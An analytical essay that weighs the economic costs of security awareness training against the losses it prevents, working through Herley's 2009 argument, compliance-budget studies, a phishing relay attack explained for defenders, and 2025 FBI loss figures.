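# The economic case against relying on user training for security

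## What is user training meant to prevent, and who pays for it?

Security awareness training teaches ordinary computer users, most often the staff of a firm or public body, to recognise attacks and avoid helping them succeed. It is one kind of security advice, a category that covers any instruction asking users to spend effort on protecting themselves, such as picking a long password, using a different one on every site, reading the web address before logging in, or taking browser warnings seriously. Banks, employers, software companies and governments all give such advice.

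Much of the training deals with phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that seems to come from someone the recipient trusts, hoping that the recipient will open a file, make a payment or give up a password. Credential phishing tricks someone into giving a password or login code to a fake site. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, cite a 2023 IBM study that ranked phishing as the largest source of successful breaches, at 16% of them. The other 84% began in other ways.

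### One attack, from email to takeover

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against adversary-in-the-middle threats with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication* describes how these attacks now work. It draws on more than 100 campaigns that the government agency detected between 2023 and early 2025, all against accounts on Entra ID, the service organisations use to log staff in to Microsoft's cloud products.

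A phishing attack typically starts with an email and a link. The email is often more convincing than the popular image of phishing, with its bad spelling and foreign princes. In 91% of the campaigns analysed, the attackers had first broken into a real organisation's email and then written to its contacts. In 59%, they used a trusted service such as SharePoint or Dropbox. The email linked to a genuine file on a genuine site, and that file contained the link to the fake page. An employee may see a known supplier sharing a document in the usual way.

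The link inside the document opens what looks like the employer's login page. The attacker's server relays traffic between the employee and the real login service, so the employee sees whatever the real service displays. When the employee types a username and password, the attacker's server records them and sends them on to the real service.

The password is correct, so the real service moves to its second check and requests a one-time code, which the employee gets by text message or from a phone app. Organisations adopted these codes because a thief who has only the password can't get past them. They don't help here, because the employee also types the code into the fake page, and the attacker's server forwards it while it is still valid. The real service then opens a session and sends the attacker's server a session cookie, a small piece of data that a browser presents afterwards to show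 that its user has already logged in. The fake site forwards the employee to an ordinary-looking page, and the employee may well notice nothing.

With the cookie, the attacker can take over the account, opening it from another computer without needing the password or the code again. Depending on the account, the attacker can then read the mail, change the bank details on an invoice, or copy the address book and email the next victims from a sender they know.

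Training can interrupt this sequence before the employee clicks or before the employee types. Most of the lessons that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests address one of these moments. Staff should consider whether the contact usually sends unsolicited files, and telephone the sender if not. They should be wary of a login page that appears when they have already logged in. They should also know which part of a web address identifies the site's owner, although the agency concedes that this is hard because the genuine Microsoft login addresses are long and a suspicious name can go unnoticed in them. Another lesson, not to reuse passwords, limits the damage afterwards by keeping a stolen password from opening the organisation's other login pages, some of which may have no second check. Once the password and code have been stolen, only the design of the login system can protect the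 account under attack. A hardware security key, a small device whose signature works only for the genuine site, would have left the relay with nothing to reuse.

### Two kinds of training

Annual awareness training is a compulsory course on security threats, usually taken online. At UC San Diego Health, the hospital system that Ho and colleagues studied, the course consists of videos and quizzes from a commercial supplier and covers several subjects, including phishing. The personnel system assigns it to new employees, who have a few weeks to finish it, and assigns it again 365 days after they complete it.

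In embedded phishing training, an organisation sends its staff simulated phishing emails during the working day, without warning. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page that explains the email was a test and shows which signs gave it away, while those who don't click get no lesson that month. The method came from research on learning, which suggested that people should remember a lesson better when it immediately follows a decision they have made. Organisations commonly track the click rate, the share of recipients who click, as a measure of how vulnerable they are.

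The two forms of training differ in whose time they take. A yearly course takes about the same time from everybody, including people who would never have fallen for anything. An embedded lesson takes time mainly from those who clicked, though everyone else still has to deal with the fake email and may become slower to open real ones. The eight-month trial by Ho and colleagues found little benefit from either form.

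### Who requires it

Some employers train their staff because they expect it to help. Training also satisfies outside requirements. In its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), the New York State Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses to give all personnel cybersecurity awareness training at least once a year. The training must cover social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, in its *July 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter* (2017), reminded American health care organisations that federal law obliges them to run a training programme for every member of the workforce, including management. The US health department also recommends, but does not require, that medium and large health organisations run simulated phishing every month. Businesses that handle payment cards are subject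 to an industry standard rather than a statute. It calls for training on hiring and at least every 12 months after that, according to the text WithPCI reproduces in *12.6.3 Personnel receive security awareness training*.

Insurers also press companies to train their staff. Marsh, an insurance broker, writes in *Cyber resilience* that certain security controls have become a minimum requirement for cover. *Why cyber insurance is a business-critical asset*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists awareness training and phishing tests among twelve controls a company needs to be insurable. Insurers' application forms cover training too. Chubb's *Cyber ERM Short Proposal Form* includes phishing simulations or other staff training, at least yearly, in a checklist of protections. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has a yes-or-no question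 on whether the applicant trains all employees.

A yes-or-no box records whether training took place, not whether anyone became harder to fool. Similarly, under the payment-card standard, assessors check the programme's records for attendance. A firm can therefore have a good reason to buy training even if the course changes nobody's behaviour, because it needs the certificate.

The New York rule also shows how cheap training can look to those who require it. Firms below any one of several size limits, such as 20 employees and contractors or $7.5 million in yearly revenue, don't have to install filters that block malicious web and email content, but they must still train all staff every year. The same firms must also use a second login check for remote access, so the rule doesn't simply favor training over technology. But training can look cheaper than a filter because firms don't get an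 invoice for the time their staff spend on it.

### Counting what an attack costs

A first estimate of the loss from an attack needs only two quantities. The victimisation rate, p, is the fraction of users the attack harms in a year. The harm per victim, H, is the hours or money each victim loses. Their product, p × H, is the expected loss per user per year, averaged over victims and non-victims.

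Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, offers a convenient example. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours putting things right. Then

p × H = 0.01 × 10 hours = 0.1 hours,

or 6 minutes per user per year, which comes to about one second a day. Those 6 minutes are also a ceiling. Advice that wiped out the attack completely would save the average user 6 minutes a year, and advice that halved the number of victims would save 3.

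The 6 minutes is an average. In a firm of 1,000 people, ten lose ten hours each and 990 lose nothing. Someone who dreads being among the ten might sensibly give up more than 6 minutes a year to avoid it, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back. The average also depends on whose harm H includes. When an attacker takes over a work account, the employee may lose an afternoon with the IT department, while the employer may lose the contents of a bank account. The rate p is the same for both, but H can differ by a factor of thousands, so an employer and an employee can both calculate correctly and still disagree about how much effort preventing the attack justifies.

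Herley distinguishes two kinds of harm. Direct loss is the money an attack takes from its victims or their banks. It is a transfer, because the attacker gains what they lose. Effort cost is the time and attention users spend following advice or cleaning up after an attack, which no one gains. The ten hours in the example are all effort cost, because no money was lost. Banks also have indirect costs, such as support calls and damage to their reputation.

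The distinction matters most for the 990 people the attack never affected. They have no direct losses and nothing to clean up, but if they follow the advice, they still spend the full effort it requires every year.

### Who bears the cost

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as the harm a factory does to people downstream when it pollutes a river. Spam is an example closer to user training. Herley takes a documented campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 of sales, and supposes that 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of someone's time. Recipients would then have lost about 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage of the time, or ten times the spammer's sales. The spammer has no reason to care about this loss because it falls on other people.

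Security advice can have the same structure, though the people who give it have better intentions. Someone who writes a password rule for a website, or adds a module to the yearly course, hopes to prevent some attacks and will probably take some of the blame if one succeeds. The time users spend complying doesn't come out of that person's budget, so each new rule looks like a small gain with no drawback, and the rules accumulate. Herley compares the result to a common pasture where each villager adds a few animals until there are more than the grass can support. Removing a rule is harder than adding one, because whoever removes it gets no credit for the time saved and risks the blame if something goes wrong.

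Unlike a website, an employer pays for its users' hours. If 1,000 staff each spend an hour on a course, the firm pays for 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of one person's work. In principle, that cost should restrain it. But the security department pays the supplier's fee while other departments pay for the hours, and a regulator or insurer that insists on the course pays for neither. The externality therefore remains within the firm, in a weaker form.

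There is also an externality in the other direction, because a careless click can harm the employer, its customers and everyone in the user's address book. This is the best reason not to leave the matter to each user's own judgement. The Canadian finding that nine in ten campaigns came through an organisation the attackers had already broken into suggests that much phishing spreads this way. Users who weigh only their own 6 minutes will take less care than the people around them would like, while advisers who ignore users' time will demand too much of it. Which error is bigger depends on p and H, on how far the advice lowers p, and on how long people take to follow it.

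Few of the parties would rely on training or technical controls alone. New York requires both training and a second login check, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends staff training alongside phishing-resistant authentication, which gives a fake site nothing it can reuse. They disagree about how much each measure contributes. The HHS Office for Civil Rights blamed a rise in health-data breaches partly on attacks that an informed workforce could have prevented. Herley argues that much of what workers learn costs more to follow than the attacks themselves cost. The Canadian agency describes phishing-resistant authentication as the only complete way to stop the relay attack before the attacker gets a working session, but acknowledges that it can be difficult to install and that most versions carry a fee. The dispute is therefore about whether to spend additional time and money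 on changing how people behave or on making systems depend less on their behavior.

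## Why might it be rational to ignore security advice?

In 2009, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people ignore most security advice because following it would leave them worse off. Security staff have long complained that users choose weak passwords and click past warnings, and some put this down to laziness. Many researchers who study the design of security tools instead blame the tools, and hope that easier ones and better teaching will change what people do.

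Following security advice takes everyone some effort every day, while the attack it guards against harms a few people, usually once each. Even a tiny daily effort, added up across all users, can therefore outweigh all the harm the attack does.

### The test

The test uses the two quantities from the earlier estimate of what an attack costs: p, the victimisation rate, and H, the harm per victim. Advice seldom stops an attack completely, so Herley adds Δp, the amount by which following the advice lowers the victimisation rate. The average user then gains Δp × H a year, and the advice is worth following only if

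cost < Δp × H,

where the cost is the time or money each user spends on following it in a year.

In the earlier example, an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. If a piece of advice would lower that rate to 0.6%, then Δp is 0.4%, and the average user would save 0.004 × 10 hours, or 2.4 minutes, a year. The advice is worth following for someone who needs two minutes a year to do so, but not for someone who needs five.

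Advice can also fail more badly than that. If

cost > p × H,

users spend more on the defence than the attack was costing them in the first place. In the example p × H is six minutes, so advice that takes ten minutes a year does more harm than the attack, however well it works.

Herley thinks that people who write security advice usually apply a much easier test, asking only whether the advice lowers the risk at all. Almost any advice passes, since extra care rarely increases the risk. But this test ignores the time users spend following the advice.

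### A minute a day against phishing

His main example is the advice to read the web address before logging in. He takes from earlier research an estimate that phishing claims 0.37% of users a year, and supposes that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the consequences. The expected loss is

p × H = 0.0037 × 10 hours = 0.037 hours,

or 2.22 minutes per user per year. If checking addresses takes a minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year, and 365 ÷ 2.22 is about 164. Even if the checking stopped every phishing attack, users would spend 164 times as much time on it as they now lose to phishing.

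Herley makes a small error here. He supposes that the advice halves the risk, then gives 0.36 seconds a day as the most time a user could spend on it without losing out. But 0.36 seconds a day is 2.22 minutes a year, the whole expected loss, so it is the break-even point for advice that removes all the risk. Advice that halves the risk saves only 1.11 minutes a year, so its break-even point is about 0.18 seconds a day. The correction strengthens his case, since it leaves users even less time to spend on the advice.

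Neither the ten hours nor the minute a day is a measurement, but the conclusion is secure for anything like a minute a day. To break even at that rate, the average victim would have to lose more than 1,600 hours, which is most of a working year. The conclusion is much less secure for a glance that takes one second a day. That adds up to about six minutes a year, still nearly three times the expected loss, but it would break even if each victim lost about 27 hours and the glance caught every fake. A loss of ten hours plus a few hundred dollars would be enough to reach that.

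### The same minute in dollars

To compare users' effort with stolen money, Herley values an hour of their time at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage at the time. He counts 180 million American adults online, so one hour from each of them is worth $2.6 billion. If each spends a minute a day reading web addresses, or about six hours a year, following that advice costs $15.9 billion a year.

He compares this with an estimate, from earlier work with his colleague Dinei Florêncio, that phishers took $60 million a year from Americans. The time victims spent cleaning up adds $96 million at the same hourly rate, for a total of $156 million, or about a hundredth of what the daily minute would cost.

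Divided among all 180 million users, the $60 million comes to 33 cents each, which a minimum-wage worker earns in under three minutes. If phishing advice takes such a worker longer than that each year, the time is worth more than the advice could save in stolen money, even if the user would otherwise have borne the whole loss.

Banks face a similar trade-off. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had 48 million customers at the time. If one in ten of them forgot a password and called to reset it, at an estimated $10 a call, the bank would spend $48 million. That is most of what phishers were stealing in the whole country. A bank that pushes its customers towards passwords they can't remember may therefore spend more on resets than it loses to thieves.

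All these figures describe American consumers in the late 2000s. The test is general, but its result would change if p or H changed.

### Password rules

Herley examines three kinds of advice, beginning with passwords. Websites commonly tell users to choose long passwords with digits and symbols, and to avoid dictionary words. They also tell users to change their passwords often and never to write them down, share them or reuse them on another site.

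Most password rules give no protection against the most common kinds of theft. A long password doesn't help a phishing victim who types it into a fake page, or someone whose computer has a keylogger, a hidden program that records what they type. Length and symbols do make a password harder to guess, but a site that locks an account after a few wrong guesses gets most of that protection anyway, and a six-digit PIN would then be enough. Strength becomes important when an attacker can guess offline, where no lockout applies. Keeping a password on a slip of paper in a wallet exposes it to someone who can get at the wallet, but not to an anonymous attacker on the internet. Changing passwords helps only if the thief waits weeks before using a stolen one.

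The rule against reusing passwords demands the most effort. The typical user in a 2007 study had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, each used at 3.9 sites. Obeying the rule would mean inventing and remembering nearly four times as many passwords. The rule protects the user only when a thief gets the password from one site and also knows the person's user name at another. Herley calls this a minor reduction in risk. That judgment is open to doubt, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security still teaches the rule to protect against this kind of attack. But *Evaluating Password Advice* (2017) cites a later finding by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot that using strong passwords without any reuse becomes effectively impossible as the number of accounts grows. It also found that advice from different sources often conflicts, so users can't follow all of it.

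Herley found no data on how much harm most security rules prevent, but he could estimate an upper limit on the benefit for PayPal's customers. The company's head of security had put its total fraud at 41 basis points, or 0.41%. Herley took this as a share of revenue, wrote it as 0.49%, and arrived at $8.8 million a year. Divided among 70 million active users, that is about 13 cents each, or one minute's work at the minimum wage. By this estimate, all the security advice customers received should have taken them no more than a minute a year to follow. But if the 0.41% was a share of the payments passing through PayPal, of which the company keeps only a small fee, the losses were many times larger.

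### Why the advice keeps growing

Early phishing pages often had web addresses made only of numbers, which trainers could easily tell users to avoid. Phishers then changed their addresses, so trainers had to add another lesson.

| What the phisher did | What users then had to learn |
|---|---|
| Put the page at a numeric address | Distrust addresses made of numbers |
| Wrote "paypa1", with the digit 1 for the last letter | Check the spelling, character by character |
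| Used the right name with the wrong country ending | Check the ending too |
| Put PayPal's name after the slash, on a free hosting service | Only what comes before the slash identifies the site |
| Joined the parts of PayPal's address with hyphens and added another domain | A hyphen is not a dot |
| Put PayPal's complete address in front of another domain | Read the site's name from right to left |

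The last trick fools people who learned the earlier lessons well. They look for PayPal's exact address and find it, spelled correctly but in the wrong place.

Genuine sites also break the rules users are taught for spotting bad web addresses. Bank of Ireland ran its online banking at an address that didn't contain the bank's name. Amazon owned the British version of its address, but Bank of the West did not own the British version of its address. Google and Yahoo! served saved copies of web pages from numeric addresses. Users must learn each exception separately, and even those who learn them all can't be sure an address is good, because the rules can only identify bad ones.

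Phishers can return to an old trick whenever people forget about it, so users can never safely drop a lesson. Each added lesson increases the effort of following the advice, but the most it can save stays at p × H unless phishing itself becomes more common or more damaging. Advice that was worth following when it was one sentence long can stop being worth it when it grows to six. Users also get advice on many subjects besides phishing. The US government's list of security tips for ordinary users had 51 entries when Herley wrote, each leading to at least a page of text.

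### Certificate warnings

His last case, certificate warnings, is the most extreme. A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the site named in the address. It guards against an attacker who intercepts traffic between the user and the site to read or alter it. If the certificate has expired or carries the wrong name, the browser shows a warning. In 2009, Firefox made users click through a series of alarming pages before it let them continue.

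Herley found that certificate warnings came almost entirely from legitimate sites whose owners had let a certificate lapse or set it up wrongly. Among the phishing sites reported to PhishTank, a public list, almost none used a certificate, and the few that did had valid ones. A site with no certificate produces no certificate error, so phishers had good reason not to use one. Herley found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. If p is close to zero, so is p × H, and any time users spend studying the warnings is a greater loss than the harm they can expect from the attack.

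The lack of evidence that certificate warnings stop attacks is only weak evidence that they don't. A user who saw a warning and turned back from a real attack would probably never know it, and nobody would record it. The warnings may also have deterred attackers from trying. Herley accepts that browsers need certificates, but he objects to asking users to judge the errors. Someone who has seen dozens of warnings, all of them false, has good reason to expect that the next one will be false too.

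### Average harm, worst-case harm and refunds

Security experts often think about the worst case, while users think about the average one. A warning about phishing describes what happens to a victim, who loses ten hours and perhaps some money. Only about one user in 270 falls victim, so the average loss across all users is 2.22 minutes. An expert who judges advice by the worst case will therefore overvalue it by a factor of about 270.

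Herley concludes that users understand the risks better than the people who lecture them, because users have learned from experience that ignoring most warnings does no harm. The calculation supports their choice to ignore warnings, but it does not show that they made that choice by understanding the risks. Someone who has never thought about the risk and has merely been lucky so far behaves the same way as someone who has weighed it correctly.

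Refunds lower H further. In the United States, the federal Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if the consumer reports the loss within two days. The rule covers most transfers other than cheques and credit card payments. Carelessness doesn't raise the limit, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Wells Fargo and the investment company Fidelity went further and promised to refund such losses in full. In Ireland, where Regulation E doesn't apply, Bank of Ireland at first refused to compensate the victims of a 2006 attack but then repaid them all.

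When the bank refunds all phishing losses, a customer who avoids phishing saves only the trouble of claiming a refund. The bank still bears the loss, so it would like its customers to be careful. But the national figure of $60 million includes all losses, regardless of who ends up paying them, and the minute a day that users would spend following the advice still costs far more.

Refunds also work as insurance, which addresses the fear of being the unlucky one. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance*, a 2009 response by a security practitioner, went further and suggested replacing training that doesn't work with phishing insurance, sold for about a dollar per person per year. One reader replied that company bank accounts lacked the protection consumers had, and that thefts from them had already led to lawsuits. So for a business, H can include the full sum stolen.

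### The compliance budget at work

Employees often break security rules even though they may be disciplined for it, whereas consumers can ignore a bank's security tips without penalty. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies. They found that the decision to comply depended on the drawbacks and benefits for the employee, and on what the employee believed the drawbacks and benefits were for the company. They concluded that each person has a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into security before they start skipping rules. They argue that managers can change this limit somewhat, but should mainly ensure that employees use their effort where it matters most.

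Angela Sasse, one of the three, had worked on the problem since a 1999 study of password rules at the telephone company BT. Her lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list what employees weigh up: physical and mental effort; interruption to their real work, including the delay and the trouble of starting again; risks to themselves, such as missing a target or getting into trouble; and risks to the company's money and reputation. The burden people perceive matters more than what a stopwatch could measure, and it builds up from one task to the next.

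Security tasks can take a lot of time. Sasse describes a burden of 30 minutes a day logging in, plus two hours a month updating passwords. Over 220 working days, the logins alone take 110 hours. People in this position work around the rules by storing passwords in email folders, sending colleagues copies of restricted documents, or buying a gadget that jiggles the mouse so that the screen never locks. Some stop taking a company laptop home or answering email in the evening, so the employer loses work without ever seeing a security problem.

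Herley's test takes each piece of advice by itself, but all of them draw on the same budget. Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security a day, and logging in takes eight while encrypting files before copying them to a memory stick takes three. The encryption rule might easily pass Herley's test, since losing a stick full of customer records could be very expensive. But the employee is still likely to drop it, because nobody can start work without logging in, while an unencrypted file copies perfectly well. Steps that people can't avoid use up their effort, leaving less for those they can skip. In the study by Beautement and colleagues, staff routinely ignored rules on encrypting laptops and portable drives, among others.

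Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists, but they can't establish its size or whether it is the same for everyone. The general picture is supported by a larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), which analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Nineteen said they behaved securely because doing so took little effort or followed from something else they had to do. In one new wing, for example, employees had no fixed desks, so they couldn't leave papers out overnight. Twenty mentioned their colleagues' influence, including a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked.

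Many of the same people broke official rules when following them took an unreasonable amount of time or made the job impossible. But they often substituted their own method, which they knew was less secure than the official one and thought was good enough. Kirlappos and colleagues call this shadow security, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff who break rules are lazy or don't care. Still, the participants were probably keener on security than the average employee, because they had volunteered through a company newsletter with encouragement from the head of security. They were also describing their own conduct. Sasse is an author of both studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, also points to a conflict between security and productive work.

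The multinational study's most important observation for training is that when a company responds to rule-breaking with an awareness campaign, but the rules themselves are the burden, staff see the campaign as more time lost to security. Their irritation then spreads to messages that would have taken very little effort to follow. A course therefore uses up some of the effort it is supposed to direct, and adding one can leave people less willing to do what it teaches.

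An employer can see the total effort that security demands of its staff and reduce it. HP built the compliance budget into a consulting service that estimates how much working time a security measure uses, according to *Human-centred security in government and commercial applications*, University College London's account of the impact of its own research. Nobody can do the same for the public. Grossman (2009), in the newspaper-style column *Human factors*, pointed out that none of the many companies a person deals with sees any advantage in cooperating with the others. A broker won't simplify its login just because a customer has already spent an hour on a social network's privacy settings.

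### The limits of the claim

Herley ends his paper with a note warning readers not to take it as encouragement to ignore security policies or advice. He accepts that much of the advice, perhaps most, does some good, and that a strong password is better than a weak one. He objects that following the advice takes users more effort than that good is worth. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), a later study of how people make security decisions, describes him as arguing that security is never better for the user, which goes further than he does. It also calls his paper theoretical, which is fair, because he didn't compare people who follow advice with people who don't, and complained that nobody had. In a comment on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he described the paper as "just an initial stab".

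He considers the argument encouraging because people who reject advice as a bad bargain may accept a better one, whereas little could be done if they rejected it out of stupidity. He first asks for a better understanding of the harm users suffer, which is mainly lost time rather than lost money. He then proposes keeping the effort of following advice in proportion to the victimisation rate, which may mean giving no advice about very rare attacks. He also wants advisers to withdraw lessons that no longer address a current threat and to say which of the remaining ones matter most, since a reader given 51 unranked tips may well choose the easiest. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) later took up part of this work by developing a formal method for identifying the costs and benefits of each kind of advice.

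Another proposal is to aim the teaching at people who are at risk. Herley mentions two such schemes with approval. PhishGuru, an early form of embedded phishing training, taught people who had just responded to a fake phishing message. The other scheme replaced known phishing pages with a page explaining what the visitor had nearly fallen for. Both save time by teaching mainly the people who clicked, but to pass the test the lesson must also lower the victimisation rate, and the trial by Ho and colleagues gives little reason to expect that it will. If the reduction, Δp, is close to zero, even a lesson of a few seconds isn't worth the user's time.

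## Does the argument hold up against evidence and current losses?

Evidence gathered since 2009 still counts against spending a minute a day reading web addresses, but it supports some other kinds of advice more strongly.

### Do people weigh costs against benefits?

If people reject security advice because following it takes more effort than it is worth, they should accept it when the benefit rises or the effort falls. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Elissa Redmiles, Michelle Mazurek and John Dickerson tested this with real money. They invited 150 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, to use a simulated bank account for five days. Some participants began with $1 and earned another $1 each day they logged in, up to $5. The others began with $5 and had to log in daily to keep it.

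The researchers told each participant that their risk of being hacked was 1%, 20% or 50%. A script chose at random who lost their money, and participants knew that there were no real hackers. They could turn on two-factor login, which required a one-time code from a text message as well as the password. The researchers told them that it would protect them either 50% or 90% of the time.

The expected benefit of the code was the stated risk times the protection times $5. That is 2.5 cents at a 1% risk with 50% protection, and $2.25 at a 50% risk with 90% protection. To find the cost, the researchers measured the time people spent on the codes and valued an hour at $4.97, their estimate of what Mechanical Turk workers earn. They called a choice utility-optimal if the participant accepted the code when it was worth more than it cost, or declined it when it wasn't. The code was never worth the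 time in the lowest-risk setting and always worth it in the highest-risk setting.

In the first round, which 125 people finished, 48% of choices were utility-optimal. The researchers then assigned new risks at random for a second round, which 107 people finished, and 58% of their choices were utility-optimal.

| Risk setting | Utility-optimal choices, round 1 | Utility-optimal choices, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
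| Lowest | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | 63% | 75% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives higher ones for the medium-risk group, 58% and 69%.

The first-round result is no better than chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The researchers conclude that people decide better when the risk is higher, but the first round gives only weak support for that. At the lowest risk the right choice was to decline, so the 33% score means about 67% accepted the code. At the highest risk, 63% accepted it. People who accepted about two times in three, whatever the risk, would have produced much the same scores. However, in the researchers' statistical model, a higher stated risk raised the odds of accepting, after allowing for the other conditions. The pattern is clearer in the second round, when 54% accepted at the lowest risk and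 75% at the highest.

Most participants made the same choice in the second round as in the first, and their first choice explained more of the variation in second-round choices than the stated risk did. The first choice alone accounted for about 35% of that variation. Adding the time each person took to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding the stated risk, the protection and the starting money raised it to 61%. Slower participants were slightly less likely to use the code the second time, which suggests that they noticed the effort.

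These results fit poorly with Herley's view that users have learned from experience which advice to skip. At the lowest risk, most participants accepted protection that cost them more than it saved, the opposite of the mistake security staff complain about. At the highest risk, more than a third refused protection worth much more than it cost, even though they knew the exact odds, which real users almost never do. The sums were small and the participants were younger and better educated than the average American, so the percentages may not carry over to real accounts.

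Herley's test survives this result, because it compares the cost of advice with its benefit however users decide.

### What phishing costs now

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center and losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, as Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) also reported. But they accounted for only $216 million, or about 1% of the losses, and aren't on the FBI's list of the ten costliest crime types.

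The average loss per phishing complaint was about $1,100. Business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate an email account to divert a payment, averaged about $123,000. Investment fraud averaged about $118,500.

We can rerun Herley's calculation by assuming that 250 million American adults are online and keeping his value of $14.50 for an hour of their time. The break-even time is the most time each user could spend on advice in a year before that time was worth more than the losses prevented, if the advice stopped the crime completely and we count only stolen money as a loss.

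| Crime | Reported loss, 2025 | Loss per user | Break-even time per year | Break-even time if true losses are 7.1 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $0.86 | 3.6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $12.19 | 50 minutes | 6 hours |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $34.59 | 2.4 hours | 17 hours |
| All reported internet crime | $20.88 billion | $83.51 | 5.8 hours | 41 hours |

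Herley estimated the losses from phishing at 3.6 minutes per user per year, made up of 1.4 minutes' worth of stolen money and 2.2 minutes of cleaning up. If cleaning up still takes as long, the total is now 5.8 minutes. Following the advice for a minute a day would therefore take 63 times as much time as it could save. Glancing at the address for one second a day would roughly break even if it caught every fake. These estimates favor the advice because they value an hour at $14.50, which is low today. At twice that rate, the stolen money would be worth only 1.8 minutes.

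The last column allows for victims who never complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that fraud often goes unreported. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, 7.1 times the FBI's total. The ratio is almost the same for cryptocurrency losses and for fraud involving AI, so the federation seems to have multiplied every figure by one factor rather than measured how often each crime goes unreported. If that factor is right for phishing, the total including cleanup is about 28 minutes a year, and the daily minute still takes 13 times as much time as it could save.

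The FBI's categories are a bigger problem than the unreported cases. Each complaint has only one crime type, so if a thief uses a phished password to divert an invoice, the loss may count as business email compromise. The FBI also reports $360 million in losses from account takeovers, which it describes as a trend rather than a crime type. Some of that money may already be counted as phishing. If none of it is, including it adds another six minutes. But the phishing category also includes fraudulent phone calls, which nobody can detect by reading a web address.

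The bottom row of the table supports Herley's argument less well. Advice that took a minute a day would be roughly worth the time if it stopped all reported internet crime. If true losses are seven times as high, it would only need to prevent about 15% of them. Reading web addresses can't prevent that much. An investment scammer typically spends time winning the victim's trust, then shows false profits on a fake trading site to encourage larger payments. Victims can read that site's address carefully and still believe that it belongs to a real company. Herley's conclusion holds for phishing but not for every kind of online fraud.

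### Has AI raised the victimisation rate?

The victimisation rate for phishing, p, depends on how many fake messages reach people and how often they work. Language models could raise both, especially for spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one recipient. Tailoring used to take a person's time for each target. If a model can do it for almost nothing, attackers can send tailored messages to people who weren't previously worth the effort.

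*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written spear phishing sent from inside the organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals. Most phishing emails aren't written by anyone that skilled. The paper also describes an earlier project that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than today's models, to write personalised messages for 600 members of the British Parliament.

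In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails and another rated phishing samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Both groups knew a moderate amount about phishing. The AI-written emails received a higher average score for realism, 4.17 against 3.77, and were rated less suspicious. Participants were less suspicious when emails were more personal and senders more credible. They remained most suspicious of emails that tried to frighten the reader, flirt, or offer a favour in return for something.

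Rating an email in a study is different from receiving it on a busy morning, so these results don't show how much p has risen, and neither do complaints to the FBI. Only 803 phishing complaints, or 0.4%, mentioned AI, but they accounted for about 5% of phishing losses. Their average loss was about $12,800, against roughly $1,100 for the rest. AI may make phishing more damaging, or people who lose a lot may look harder into how it happened. The count also depends on victims knowing that AI was involved, and the FBI thinks many don't. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in reported AI-related losses.

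If AI doubled the harm from phishing, the break-even time would rise from 5.8 minutes a year to 11.6. The harm would have to rise 63-fold for the break-even time to reach a minute a day. AI also makes some advice less effective, because looking for clumsy spelling catches fewer fakes when a model writes the email. Greater harm from phishing therefore strengthens the case for doing something about it, but not necessarily for teaching people to spot it.

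### When the average misleads

Although the average loss from online crime is low, some victims lose their savings. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over told the FBI they had each lost more than $100,000. A retired person who loses that much may have no way to earn it back.

Economists can count a ruinous loss for more than its dollar value. They often assume that halving someone's wealth does equal harm whether that person started rich or poor. On that assumption, avoiding a small chance of losing half one's wealth is worth 1.4 times the expected loss, and avoiding a small chance of losing 90% is worth 2.6 times. A standard formula for more cautious people raises the figure for a 90% loss to ten times. Even if every dollar lost to phishing counted ten times, the stolen money would justify only 36 minutes of effort per user per year, a tenth of what a minute a day adds up to.

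Most of the ruinous losses also come from crimes other than phishing. Among people aged 60 or over, the average phishing complaint involved about $1,600 and the average investment fraud complaint about $208,000. If 70 million Americans of that age are online, they lose an average of about $50 a year each to investment fraud, or about three and a half hours of their time at Herley's rate. A yearly ten-minute talk on investment scams would be worth the time if it prevented one in twenty of those losses. It might not prevent that many, but the target is reasonable.

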